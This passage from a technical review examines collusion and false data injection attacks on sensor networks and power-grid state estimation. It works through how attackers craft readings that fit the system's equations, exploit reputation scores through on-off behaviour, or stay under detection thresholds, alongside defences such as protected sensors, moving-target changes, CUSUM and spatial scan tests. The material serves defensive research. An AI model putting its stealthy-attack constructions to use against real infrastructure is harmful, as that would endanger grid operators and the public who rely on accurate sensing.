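For three of the methods, a few colluders did little harm, and in one case even helped, but a few more made every answer wrong. Maguluri and colleagues estimate that this happens when there are roughly as many colluders as honest sources that agree on the right answer, typically 14 per text here. With up to five colluders, CRH, CATD and ACCU beat a simple majority vote. With ten, CATD and ACCU did 29 percentage points worse than a majority vote, because they had given the colluders high trust scores.

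Fake sources did more damage when they coordinated. In another experiment, which used book-authorship data, ten fake sources per book hardly affected any of the four methods when each source gave a different wrong answer. When all ten gave the same wrong answer, TruthFinder's share of correct answers dropped to 1%. Thermometers rarely agree exactly, so the threshold does not apply directly to a weather network.

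Maguluri and colleagues' own system resisted the attack by ranking sources on evidence from before the attack began, such as workers' scores on a separate qualification test. New fake workers had no test scores, so they could not outrank established ones. The system labelled 93% of the texts correctly even with 20 colluders per text. The protection would be much weaker if the attacker took over established workers, or a weather station with years of good readings.

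### Sensors that report correctly first

A reputation based on past behaviour makes it harder for a new participant to do damage. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RDPP-TD*, add one to CRH. Each participant's reputation is

C = successes / (successes + failures)

where a success is a reading close to the final estimate. The method multiplies the CRH weight by this reputation. Wu and colleagues simulated participants reporting on air quality and weather in Chinese cities, using real measurements as the truth. When 80% of the participants colluded, the new method was far more accurate than CRH, the mean or the median.

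The advantage depended on the colluders having low reputations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the estimate fell from 0.82 to 0.41 as the colluders' reputation rose from 0.2 to 0.5. With 40% colluders, the same rise reduced the quality only from 0.98 to 0.91. Excluding participants with low reputations kept the quality above 0.9 even with 80% colluders, but no colluder in that test had a reputation above 0.5. An attacker who had built up a higher reputation would pass the screening.

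Security researchers call this an on-off attack. *RCoD*, a paper on combining data from mobile devices, describes participants who report correctly for a long time to gain reputation and then inject false readings, and says that most existing methods fail to detect them. *Trust in Edge-Enabled IoT Security* (2026), a survey, lists on-off attacks alongside colluding devices that raise each other's reputation. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) warns that attackers can also accumulate reputation during the training of a machine-learning model and so gain more influence over later rounds.

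Under the success formula, a station with a long record of correct readings loses reputation slowly. Suppose a station sends 1,000 correct hourly readings, which takes about six weeks, and then sends false ones for 100 hours, or about four days. Even if the aggregator counts every false reading as a failure, the station's reputation only falls to 0.91. If four stations in the district do this together and control the estimate, the aggregator will count their false readings as successes and the correct readings from the three honest stations as failures. The honest stations will fall to 0.91, while the colluding stations stay at 1.

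Giving older readings less weight makes the score respond faster. If each new report reduces the influence of all earlier ones by 5%, a perfect reputation falls below 0.5 after 14 recognised failures. But the station then needs only 32 correct readings to return to 0.9. An attacker could repeat this cycle and send false readings about 30% of the time.

One response is to make trust slow to earn. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) does this for servers that store and share data, using a correction that prevents a few good interactions from producing a high score. The same rule in a weather network would also keep an honest station's weight low for some time after a repair. Rezvani and colleagues instead judge each block of readings separately, so a good record gives an attacker no advantage, but this also discards what the aggregator has learned about honest sensors.

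Attackers can also behave well when they expect a test and send false data the rest of the time. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Aggregation against General Colluding Attackers*, study surveys in which people add random noise to their answers for privacy. Their method estimates the colluders' combined effect on the average and removes it, without scoring individuals. It works only if fewer than half of the participants collude. The initial design collected two answers from each person, one to look for colluders and one to calculate the average. Attackers who knew this could give a normal first answer and a false second one, so the final design uses the same answers for both purposes. A weather service that inspects its stations only on announced dates gives attackers a similar opportunity.

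Direct observation is harder to manipulate than agreement among sensors. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026) describes simulated drones that map a building together while one compromised drone operates several fake identities, some of which build trust slowly. Each honest drone compares the map data it receives with its own observations and rejects an identity once there is 99% confidence that more than 2% of that identity's data are wrong. The drones also check that a physical drone is present at each identity's claimed position, and use data only from identities that enough teammates have confirmed. The main remaining weakness is collusion, since two compromised drones could confirm each other's fake identities.

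## False readings that fit the system's equations

Trust scores compare sensors that measure roughly the same thing. In some networks, sensors measure different quantities that are related by a known equation. For example, the power flowing into a junction of a power grid has to equal the power flowing out, so readings from meters on three lines that meet there can be checked against each other even though all three differ. This check catches many false readings, but an attacker who knows the equations can choose false readings that satisfy them and so pass the check.

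### Estimating the state of a power grid

A power grid's control centre uses readings from many meters to estimate the state of the grid, a list of numbers from which it can calculate every power flow. In a common simplified model, the state consists of the voltage angle at each bus, a point where lines meet. The angle describes the timing of the alternating voltage at that bus. The power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends.

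The measurement model is

z = Hx + e

where x holds the *n* unknown state values, z holds the *m* readings and e holds the noise. Each row of the matrix H is the formula for one sensor's noise-free reading. Operators install more sensors than there are unknowns, so some of the readings can serve as checks on the others.

The control centre then looks for the state that fits the readings best. Weighted least squares picks the x̂ that minimises the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by that sensor's noise variance. The solution is

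x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal matrix of one over each variance. The residual test adds up what is left over,

J = Σ (z_i − ẑ_i)² / σ_i²

where ẑ = Hx̂ holds the readings that the estimated state implies. If the noise is normally distributed and no reading is false, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, one for each spare reading. The operator raises an alarm when J is above a limit that honest readings would exceed only, say, 1% of the time.

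### Three meters at a junction

Suppose two lines carry x1 and x2 megawatts (MW) into a junction and a third line carries the total away. Meters A, B and C measure x1, x2 and x1 + x2, each with a noise standard deviation of 1 MW. The true flows are 30, 20 and 50 MW.

With three readings and two unknowns, there is only one equation to check, A + B = C. If the readings break it by w = A + B − C, least squares spreads the mismatch evenly. The residuals are w/3, w/3 and −w/3, so J is w²/3. The 1% limit on J for one degree of freedom is 6.6. The four cases below ignore noise.

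| False offsets | Readings of A, B and C | Estimate of x1 and x2 | Residuals | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 20, 50 | 30, 20 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A +6 | 36, 20, 50 | 34, 18 | 2, 2, −2 | 12 |
| A +6 and C +6 | 36, 20, 56 | 36, 20 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A +6 and B −6 | 36, 14, 50 | 36, 14 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Altering A alone sets off the alarm, but the three residuals are the same size, so the operator can't tell whether A is 6 MW too high, B is 6 MW too high or C is 6 MW too low. Altering A and C together leaves the residuals unchanged and doesn't set off the alarm. It also moves the estimate of x1 by the full 6 MW instead of 4 MW.

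### Why the residual does not change

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works for any system of the form z = Hx + e. Let a be the list of false offsets, and suppose that a = Hc for some list of numbers c. Write K for (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW, so that x̂ = Kz. Multiplying K by H gives the identity matrix, so the new estimate is

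K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by exactly c, and the residual does not change, even when the readings are noisy. In the junction, c = (6, 0) gives Hc = (6, 0, 6), which is the attack on A and C.

The false readings are z + Hc = H(x + c) + e, which is exactly what untampered sensors would have reported if the true state had been x + c. A stricter alarm limit or a better formula applied to the same readings would therefore not help. The operator's only ground for suspicion is that x + c is an unlikely state for the grid, and knowing that takes information from outside these readings, such as a demand forecast.

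Engineers already knew that several bad readings could interact and make a good one look like the worst, and they had developed methods for finding such groups. Liu and colleagues pointed out that all of these methods start searching only after detecting a large residual, so they miss bad readings that leave the residual normal.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to control every sensor whose entry in Hc is not zero. In the journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that an attacker with more than m − n sensors can find a suitable c, whichever sensors they are. Leaving the other sensors unaltered puts fewer than n conditions on the n numbers in c, so some nonzero c meets them all. In the junction, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. In the seven-station district, where all the stations measure one temperature, m − n is 6, so the attacker would have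 to raise all seven readings by the same amount to leave the residual unchanged.

A large grid can be easier to attack than this suggests, because an error in one voltage angle affects only the readings of nearby meters. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. In most cases, ten compromised meters were enough to shift one chosen state value by a chosen amount, although the general rule would have required more than 800.

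The attacker also has to know H, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The layout changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The proof relies on the simplified linear model, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may have limited effect on large grids, where the real equations are noticeably nonlinear.

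The 2009 report warned that later calculations might amplify the errors and lead to "catastrophic impacts". The later version, a 2011 article, says more cautiously that the effect depends on how the control centre uses the estimates, and that experienced operators may notice something odd.

### Protecting a well-chosen set of sensors

If the attacker can't alter a sensor, the entry of Hc for that sensor must be zero. Each protected sensor therefore rules out some choices of c. When the protected sensors alone are enough to determine the whole state, the only choice left is c = 0, which is no attack. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting such a set, which it calls basic measurements, is necessary and sufficient for detecting these attacks. It also considers verifying some state values independently.

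Protecting any two of the junction's three meters is enough to block the attack, because altering the remaining one breaks the equation. If only meter C is protected, the attacker can still raise A and lower B by the same amount.

This defence requires at least as many protected sensors as there are unknowns. The 300-bus test grid has 299 unknowns, because one of its 300 angles serves as the reference for the others, so at least 299 meters need protection, or about 27% of the total. The choice of meters also matters, because two meters at opposite ends of the same line provide the same information in this model. Making a sensor trustworthy in practice is a separate problem.

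### Noticing an attack and correcting it

The junction's operator could tell that one meter was giving a false reading, but not which one. Control theorists describe this difference more generally in terms of observability. A system is observable if noise-free readings determine its state, and *k*-sparse observable if it remains observable after any *k* sensors are removed.

In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) proved that the exact state can be recovered despite *k* false sensors if and only if the system is 2*k*-sparse observable. Detecting that some sensors are false requires only *k*-sparse observability. Both results assume that there is no noise and that the operator does not know which sensors are false.

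| System | Sensors | Most sensors that can be removed | False sensors it can always notice | False sensors it can always correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven stations measuring one temperature | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Five stations along a valley where temperature changes at a steady rate | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Three meters at a junction | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, explain why false readings are easier to detect than to correct by comparing sensors to error-correcting codes, which computers use to repair damaged messages. If any two valid messages differ in at least four symbols, changing up to three symbols can never turn one valid message into another, so the receiver will notice the damage. But after only two changes, the message may be equally close to two valid ones, and the receiver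 can't tell which was sent. Similarly, in a *k*-sparse observable system, the honest readings for two different states always differ in at least *k* + 1 sensors, so false readings from up to *k* sensors can be detected but not always corrected.

When four of the district's seven stations read 3 °C too high, J is about 62, ignoring noise. The 1% limit for six degrees of freedom is 16.8, so the residual test raises an alarm, whereas a comparison with the neighbours' median would pass all four false stations. But the test doesn't show whether the four warm stations or the three cool ones are wrong, and going by the majority would give the wrong answer. The test would also raise an alarm if part of the district really were 3 °C warmer, because the model uses a single temperature for the whole district.

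### Two worlds with the same readings

The proof of the limit on correction uses two situations that produce identical data. If a system is not 2k-sparse observable, there is a set of 2k sensors whose removal leaves two different states, x and x′, that produce identical readings on the remaining sensors. Divide the 2k sensors into two groups of *k*, P and Q.

- In one world the true state is x, and the attacker makes the sensors in P report what they would report if the state were x′.
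- In the other world the true state is x′, and the attacker makes the sensors in Q report what they would report if the state were x.

In both worlds, P reports the values for x′, Q reports the values for x, and the remaining sensors report values that are the same for both states. Each world has *k* false sensors. No method can reliably recover the state, however much computing power it has, because it would have to give different answers for the same data.

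The reverse also holds. Suppose the system is 2*k*-sparse observable and two explanations fit the data, each with at most *k* corrupted sensors. Between them, the explanations involve at most 2*k* corrupted sensors. The remaining sensors are uncorrupted under both explanations and are enough to determine the state, so both explanations must give the same state.

The limit is half because, if k sensors are false and k is half the total or more, removing 2k sensors leaves no data, so the system isn't observable. For example, if two of four thermometers in a room read 20 °C and the other two read 23 °C, either pair could be the false one.

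Even the best systems fail once an attacker controls half the sensors, and some fail sooner. Suppose five stations stand 1 km apart along a valley where the temperature is known to change at a steady rate, possibly zero, and they report 20, 20, 20, 23 and 24 °C. If the valley is at 20 °C throughout, the last two readings are false. If it warms by 1 °C per kilometre, the correct readings are 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 °C, and the second and third stations' readings are false. Either way, two of the five readings are false. An attacker with 40% of the sensors can therefore make the true state impossible to identify, because the readings have to determine both the temperature at the first station and the rate of change, instead of a single unknown.

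### What noise changes

Because readings are noisy, an operator must tolerate small mismatches, and an attacker can keep false readings within that tolerance. Suppose meters B and C at the junction are protected and the attacker adds 4 MW to A. Ignoring noise, J is 5.3, below the limit of 6.6, and the estimate of x1 moves by 2.7 MW. Liu and colleagues also studied attacks that add such tolerated errors to an offset the check cannot otherwise detect. In their simulations, an attacker who could not carry out the original attack could still shift the estimate this way.

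Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, proved that the damage is bounded if the noise is bounded. If noise in the district never exceeds 1.5 °C, their test allows each station to differ from the average by up to 4.0 °C. If all seven stations pass and at least one is honest, the average is within 4.0 °C of the honest station, which is within 1.5 °C of the truth, so the average is wrong by at most 5.5 °C. That limit offers little protection against an attacker who only wants to add 3 °C. The four-station attack would normally pass, because the test allows for the worst possible noise at every station. The chi-square test assumes ordinary noise and catches the attack easily.

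A longer record helps separate noise from false readings. Mishra and colleagues assume that at most *k* of *p* sensors give false readings, and they run a Kalman filter on every group of *p* − *k* sensors. The filter predicts the system's next state and corrects the prediction with each new reading. They accept a group if its readings stay consistent with the filter's estimate over a long enough period.

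An accepted group may still contain false sensors. *Secure State Estimation* (2015), a shorter version of the work, explains why this does little harm when the sensors all measure a single quantity. As long as fewer than half of the sensors are false, every group of p − k includes at least one honest sensor. If the false readings pulled the estimate far from the truth for long, the honest sensor's readings would no longer match the estimate and the group would fail the check.

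Over time, the method's average squared error comes arbitrarily close to the error from using only the uncompromised sensors in the worst case, where the attacker has compromised the most useful ones. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker could make the compromised sensors report zero.

In one simulation with five sensors, two of them false, only the honest group passed out of ten possible groups of three. With 50 sensors, ten of them false, there are about 10 billion possible groups. Mishra and colleagues developed a search that rules out many groups at once and was about ten times faster for 15 sensors. Even so, trying combinations looks impractical for a network of thousands of home weather stations.

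### What a record over time adds

Many systems also change over time according to known equations. Suppose three gauges measure the water level in a reservoir that rises each hour by a constant unknown inflow. One reading gives only the level, but two successive readings from the same gauge also give the inflow. Any one gauge is therefore enough to determine both, so the system is 2-sparse observable and can correct for one false gauge.

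The equations also restrict an attacker who controls all three gauges. A constant offset in the readings looks like a higher level, and a steadily growing offset looks like a larger inflow. An offset that appears for one hour and then vanishes fits neither explanation. But equations that link readings over time can't overcome the half limit, because removing every sensor leaves no data.

A test that runs over time usually uses innovations, the differences between new readings and the values predicted from earlier ones. *Worst-case Analysis of Innovation-based Linear Attack on Remote State Estimation* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2016) considers a chi-square detector that adds up squared innovations over a time window. A small, persistent error is harder to hide from this detector because it adds to the total at every step.

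A chi-square detector can miss an attack that changes the sign of the data but not the squares. This can happen when each sensor sends its innovation, the difference between its reading and the predicted value, instead of the reading itself. If a lone sensor measures 1 °C above the prediction, the attacker reports 1 °C below it. The squared innovation is still 1, and the reversed values have the same normal distribution as the real ones, so checking a longer window of reports doesn't help. Every false report pushes the estimate in the wrong direction.

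This is much harder when there are several sensors. If the prediction is too low, all the sensors tend to measure above it, and a sensor that always reports the opposite stands out. Guo and colleagues show that the attacker has to know the other sensors' innovations and preserve their correlations with the false one. The attacker can reverse only the part of the innovation that can't be inferred from the other sensors. If they imply an innovation of +0.8 and the compromised sensor measured +1.1, the false value is +0.5. The attacker also has to falsify the predictions that the aggregator sends back to the sensors, or the honest sensors' data will reveal that the estimate is wrong. Under these conditions, an attacker limited to one sensor does the most damage by choosing the most accurate one.

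Another defence limits how much any reading can change the estimate. *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that caps the difference between a reading and its predicted value. With a prediction of 20 °C and a cap of 1 °C, readings of 23 °C and 30 °C both count as 21 °C. He and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded under certain conditions, even if the attacker keeps switching between sensors. Mishra and colleagues had assumed that the same sensors give false readings throughout.

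Too high a cap gives attackers more influence, but with too low a cap, honest readings barely correct the estimate after a real change. For cases where the set of false sensors stays the same, He and colleagues add a detector whose limits tighten as it identifies more of them.

### Changing the equations

An attacker who needs to know H may fail if H changes. In a moving-target defence, the operator deliberately alters the system and keeps the new values secret. For example, some power lines have devices that adjust their admittance, which determines how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle. After such a change, an attack that fits the old equations may leave a residual under the new ones.

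Suppose the operator of a system like the junction secretly changes meter C's formula from x1 + x2 to 1.2·x1 + x2. An attacker who doesn't know about the change adds 6 MW to both A and C, but C should now rise by 7.2 MW. The equation is off by 1.2 MW, which gives a J of only 0.4. The same kind of attack would have to add about 24 MW to set off the alarm. When there is noise, a small secret change exposes only large attacks.

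The attacker can also avoid the part of the formula that the operator changed. Adding 6 MW to B and C goes undetected because the change did not affect how the formula uses x2. The attacker needs to know which part changed, but not the new number.

Sun, Esnaola and Poor (2024), in *Stealth Attacks Against Moving Target Defense for Smart Grid*, proved the corresponding result for power grids. Someone who knows the original H and which lines the operator has adjusted can still construct an attack that leaves the residual unchanged. The attack introduces the same error in the voltage angles at both ends of each adjusted line, so the difference between them stays correct and the line's new admittance doesn't matter.

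Their countermeasure is to adjust enough lines to form a spanning tree, a set of lines that connects every bus without any loops. Each adjusted line forces the buses at its ends to have the same error, so every bus has the same error as the reference bus. That error is zero because the reference bus's angle is fixed.

A spanning tree required between 63% and 73% of the lines in the five test grids that Sun and colleagues examined. When the operator adjusted fewer than 40% of the lines, chosen at random, the attack was always possible. In simulations of a 30-bus grid, adjusting a single line raised the chance of detection only slightly, even when the attacker didn't know which line had been adjusted.

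The spanning tree rules out this construction, but not every attack. If the operator in the junction example changed C's formula to 1.2·x1 + 1.1·x2, some false readings would still fit it, and an attacker who learned the new numbers could calculate those readings. According to Sun and colleagues, attackers can infer some information about a grid from its measurements, so an operator may have to keep changing the values.

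Obata, Kobayashi and Yamashita (2022), in *Sensor Scheduling-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks*, propose randomly choosing the sensors used for each estimate. This can expose an attacker who altered only the sensors the operator was expected to use, but not one whose offsets satisfy a = Hc across the whole network, because those readings fit the equations for any selection of sensors.

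## Statistical tests for coordinated anomalies

Physical equations link the readings in a power grid, but no exact equation links one weather station's readings to another's. Statistical tests for weather networks instead use records of how the stations usually vary together. By comparing a whole group of readings with that record, they can detect an offset too small to notice at any one station. However, real weather also changes whole groups of readings, which makes it difficult to distinguish from a coordinated anomaly.

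### What pooling gains

Suppose the attacker adds only 0.25 °C to the four compromised stations in the seven-station district. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, so at one station the offset is half a standard deviation and nobody would notice it. But four stations and 25 independent times give 100 readings, and averaging them divides the noise by √100. The offset becomes

0.25 / (0.5/√100) = 5

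standard errors. Noise alone produces a deviation that large less than once in a million tests.

This calculation assumes that the defender knows the true temperature. If the defender uses a forecast instead, with an error of about 0.3 °C that stays the same for all 25 times, the offset is only 0.8 standard deviations of the combined error. More readings won't help, because averaging reduces the stations' noise but not the forecast's error.

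The three honest stations could also serve as the reference. Across 25 measurement times, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 0.076 °C, so the offset is 3.3 standard errors. But this shows only that the groups differ, and a real difference of a quarter of a degree is not unusual within a district.

The errors at the 25 times also have to be independent. If each station's error has a correlation of 0.8 with its error one reading earlier, the offset is less than two standard errors even when measured against the true temperature.

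Without any reference, pooling can't expose a shared offset at all. Write the readings of a group as

x_{i,t} = T + d + e_{i,t}

where T is the true temperature and d is the false offset. A temperature of 20 °C with an offset of 0.25 °C gives exactly the same distribution of readings as a real temperature of 20.25 °C with no offset. A million readings would give a very precise value for T + d and no information about how to divide it between the two.

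### The cost of false alarms

Fifty stations reporting every ten minutes send 7,200 readings a day. A test that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 72 false alarms a day, or about 26,000 a year. If one attack a year falsifies all the readings from four stations for a day, it produces 576 false readings. Even if the test catches every one, only about 2% of the year's alarms will be real.

To reduce false alarms to one a month across the whole network, the operator has to raise the limit from about 2.6 to 4.6 standard deviations. With the district's residuals, that is a rise from 1.4 to 2.5 °C, and most false offsets of 2 °C would then go undetected.

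Testing groups of stations can produce even more false alarms, because there are far more groups than stations. Testing each of the 230,300 possible groups of four at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,300 false alarms every ten minutes, so a practical test has to cover only selected groups or use a much lower false-alarm rate per group.

### Learning how stations vary together

The defender can avoid choosing groups by testing all the stations' readings as a single list. From a table of past readings, with one row per hour and one column per station, the defender calculates each station's average and the covariance matrix, then uses them to find the Mahalanobis distance D² of each new row. This is the distance used earlier to compare one station with its neighbours, applied here to compare a whole hour with past hours.

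A few hours of false readings in the record could inflate the covariances and mask later attacks. Robust estimates, such as the minimum covariance determinant, guard against this. That method looks for the most tightly clustered half of the rows and calculates the averages and covariances from those alone, so it can cope with false rows as long as they make up less than about half of the record.

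Suppose the district's temperature varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the same at every station, and each station adds its usual noise. The 1% limit on D² for seven stations is 18.5. An offset of 3 °C gives these values in an hour when the true temperature is average, if we ignore noise.

| Compromised stations | D² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 |
| 2 | 51 |
| 3 | 62 |
| 4 | 62 |
| 5 | 52 |
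| 6 | 31 |
| 7 | 0.4 |

Like the residual test described earlier, this test raises an alarm when one to six stations report false readings, but it doesn't identify which ones. When all seven do, D² is close to zero, because an even 3 °C rise across the district is ordinary weather.

Smaller offsets take more data to detect. When four stations are each offset by 1.5 °C, D² for one hour is 15, which is below the limit. The sum of D² over two hours is 31, just above the two-hour limit of 29.

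Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the same table to find the patterns that account for most of the variation. In the district, the first pattern is all seven stations rising and falling together, which accounts for 99% of the variance. A larger network would have more patterns, such as the coast cooling while the interior warms. The defender subtracts the main patterns from each new row and raises an alarm if the sum of the squared remainders exceeds a threshold.

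PCA misses false readings that follow one of the subtracted patterns, for the same reason that a check against a power grid's equations misses false readings that satisfy them. Here, though, the patterns come from past readings, so anyone who has those readings can calculate them too, and many weather networks publish their data.

Nearest-neighbour scores make fewer assumptions about how the data are distributed. *In-Network Outlier Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Branch, Giannella and colleagues, 2009) describes a method in which sensors find outliers by exchanging messages only with other sensors in radio range, and reports simulations using real data from 53 sensors. One score it uses is the distance from a reading to the *k*-th closest other reading. This score was accurate on ordinary data, but the choice of *k* would matter a great deal in an attack. With *k* = 3 and no noise,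 each of the district's four false readings scores zero because three others have the same value, while each of the three honest readings scores 3 °C.

### Searching the map for clusters

The spatial scan statistic, which epidemiologists use to look for clusters of disease, tests only groups of stations that are close together. Its input is a map of the stations' residuals at one time. The computer moves a circle over the map, changes its size, and compares the stations inside with those outside. For *k* stations inside and n − k outside, the score is

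z = (average inside − average outside) / (σ·√(1/k + 1/(n − k)))

The search returns the circle with the highest score and the probability that noise alone would produce a score at least that high. The computer can estimate this probability by repeating the search on simulated noise.

Suppose the four compromised stations read 1 °C too high and one circle contains only them. Each reading is just two standard deviations out, but together they score 3.8. If the search covers 500 circles, a cautious limit that keeps the false-alarm rate at 1% per search is about 4.3, so this attack narrowly escapes detection. Averaging two rounds of readings raises the score to 5.4, which is above the limit. With a search every ten minutes, the 1% rate still means one or two false alarms a day.

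The scan statistic locates a cluster, but a real burst of warm air over the same four stations would get the same score.

Wavelet analysis also looks for clusters, by comparing averages at several scales. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, takes the difference between neighbouring stations, then between neighbouring pairs, then between groups of four, and so on. It can expose the false warm spot with gentle edges that passed a neighbour check earlier. With one more uncompromised station added to that valley, the false offsets along the row are 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 3, 1.5, 0 and 0 °C.

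| Comparison | Largest difference | In standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two stations | 1.5 °C | 2.1 |
| Two pairs | 3.0 °C | 6.0 |
| Two groups of four | 1.1 °C | 3.2 |

Neighbouring stations differ by little more than noise might explain, but neighbouring pairs of stations differ by far more. Because the warm spot has gradual edges, a test at a single scale can miss it, but testing at several scales reveals it.

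The method in *Don't fool me!*, by Illiano and colleagues, uses wavelets and also identifies the sensors responsible for false readings. Salem, Liu and Mehaoua (2013) used wavelets for accidental errors. In *A Lightweight Anomaly Detection Framework for Medical Wireless Sensor Networks*, they combined Haar wavelets with an outlier filter so that sensors on a patient's body would raise an alarm in an emergency but not because of a faulty measurement.

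A real warm spot of the same shape would produce the same differences at every scale. The defender can treat the pattern as suspicious only if they know that the valley doesn't normally look like this or that the pattern is changing abnormally over time.

### When the correlation changes

An attacker can keep every reading within its normal range and still disturb the way sensors vary together. Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, give a simple measure of this. They calculate the correlation R_ij between every two sensors in the period under test and again in the normal period before it, and take the largest change:

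Δ = max |R_ij(test) − R_ij(normal)|

Suppose the temperature at two stations varies by 3 °C over a day. With the usual noise, their readings have a correlation of 0.97. An attacker who hides a heat burst by reporting 20 °C plus a little random noise at one station reduces the correlation to about zero, even though 20 °C is a normal temperature.

However, adding a constant to one station's readings doesn't change any correlation. If the district's four stations had read 3 °C too high throughout the period, Δ would have been the same. The measure is therefore better at finding invented or replayed data than at finding a steady bias, and a defender would want to run it alongside a test of the averages.

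Where sensors are sparse, a defender can compare different kinds of measurement. In *Exploiting correlations to detect false data injections in low-density wireless sensor networks*, Hau and Lupu (2019) learned how each sensor's data varied over time with data from sensors of other types. An attacker who falsifies temperature, for example, might also have to falsify humidity at a plausible delay. Hau and Lupu also modelled an attacker who plans consistent false readings across several sensors to evade detection, and tested their method against this model.

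In 2015, Illiano and Lupu presented an algorithm for denser networks that identifies false readings and estimates the true values even when several compromised sensors collude. They evaluated it on three datasets from different kinds of network and found that the trade-offs in its design depended on the application.

### Linking pairs of sensors into groups

Hu, Yang and Yang (2023), in *A Novel Diagnosis Scheme against Collusive False Data Injection Attack*, addressed adjacent sensors whose false readings agree. Their method compares only nearby sensors with each other, but combines the results across the whole network.

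The method first predicts each sensor's reading from its own past readings. It then treats two adjacent sensors as consistent if their pair of readings falls inside an ellipse around the predicted values, with the ellipse's shape determined by PCA. Special devices called watchdogs overhear the readings and make these comparisons, so a compromised sensor can't alter its neighbours' data in transit.

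The base station then joins consistent sensors into groups. If a sensor in one group is inconsistent with a sensor in another, it gives the two groups opposite labels. Finally, it counts the sensors with each label and treats the smaller set as compromised.

Applied to the district alone, this would reject the three honest stations. But if those three are consistent with honest stations just outside, and those with others further away, they join a group of 46, and the four false stations become the minority. The method uses a network-wide majority without comparing thermometers 50 km apart. It would probably miss the false warm spot in the valley, though. If stations within 2 °C of each other count as consistent, every 1.5 °C step passes, and the false stations join the same group as the honest ones.

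Hu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated networks and on 45 real air-quality sensors in Kraków. In the simulations of collusion, compromised sensors read 10% too high or too low. The method made fewer errors than both a simpler version of itself and an earlier voting scheme, and it did better in dense networks.

Hu and colleagues ran their experiments on an easier problem than the one their paper describes. They assume that an attacker concentrates on a small area, but they chose the compromised sensors at random, up to 30% of the network. They also assume that no real events occur. One of their measures, "diagnosis accuracy", is the number of sensors flagged divided by the number compromised, so flagging ten honest sensors in place of ten false ones would score 100%. They also report the rates of false alarms and missed sensors, which don't have this flaw.

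A later paper by the same researchers, *A Framework for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (Hu, Yang and Yang, 2024), adapts the method to larger networks. It first sorts sensors into groups whose readings vary together, then models how the correlation within each group changes over time.

### Slow drift

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, can catch a slow bias, such as the drift of 0.05 °C a day described earlier, by adding up small deviations until they become noticeable. Its input is a series of residuals r_t, and it calculates

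S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + r_t − k)

The allowance *k* keeps ordinary noise from building up in the sum *S*. The test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. A second sum detects drift in the other direction.

Suppose the aggregator checks one residual a day from each station, with a standard deviation of 0.54 °C. Textbooks commonly set *k* to half a standard deviation and *h* to five standard deviations, which here are 0.27 °C and 2.7 °C. Without noise, the drift would set off the alarm on day 16, when the thermometer reads 0.8 °C too high, while the fixed 2 °C limit would not catch it until day 41. At these settings, the upward test raises a false alarm about once in 930 days at one station, or roughly every 19 days across 50 stations.

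The test still depends on a reliable reference for the residuals. If four of the district's seven stations drift together and each station's residual is its difference from the average of the other six, the false stations appear to drift upward by 0.025 °C a day and the honest ones downward by 0.033 °C. The alarm goes off for the honest stations on day 21 and for the false ones on day 26. If all seven stations drift together, the alarm never goes off.

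A related method, the sequential probability ratio test, adds up the evidence for and against an attack until one side reaches a limit. Parras and Zazo (2019), in *Using One Class SVM to Counter Intelligent Attacks*, say that sensor networks use the test widely because it needs few messages, which saves battery power. The test assumes that the distributions being tested stay the same, but an intelligent attacker can change behaviour part-way through. Parras and Zazo proposed adding a machine-learning classifier to counter such attackers.

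Timing can also help separate real events from false ones. Shukla and Qiao's 2007 paper, *A Robust Statistical Scheme to Monitor Transient Phenomenon in Sensor Networks*, uses the fact that a gas leak reaches neighbouring sensors after a delay. Each sensor reports its latest reading along with the average and variance of a recent window of, for instance, 100 readings. While a real leak spreads, the sensors' latest readings may differ, but their recent averages should be similar.

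Their first check limits how far any two readings may differ, given how fast the gas level can change and spread. In an early analysis of what an attacker who knows the test could achieve, Shukla and Qiao calculated how much the attacker could gain if this were the only check. With a permitted difference of 100 units and honest readings spread over 30, one false sensor can add 70 units without detection, which moves the average of a group of five by 14. The comparison of averages and a further check on the spread of readings reduce how much false data an attacker can add undetected.

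### Neural networks that predict each sensor

Recent detectors use neural networks to learn the relationships between sensors. Many are autoencoders, which compress a set of readings and try to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. But *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that a large model may also learn to reconstruct subtle false readings, which keeps the error small.

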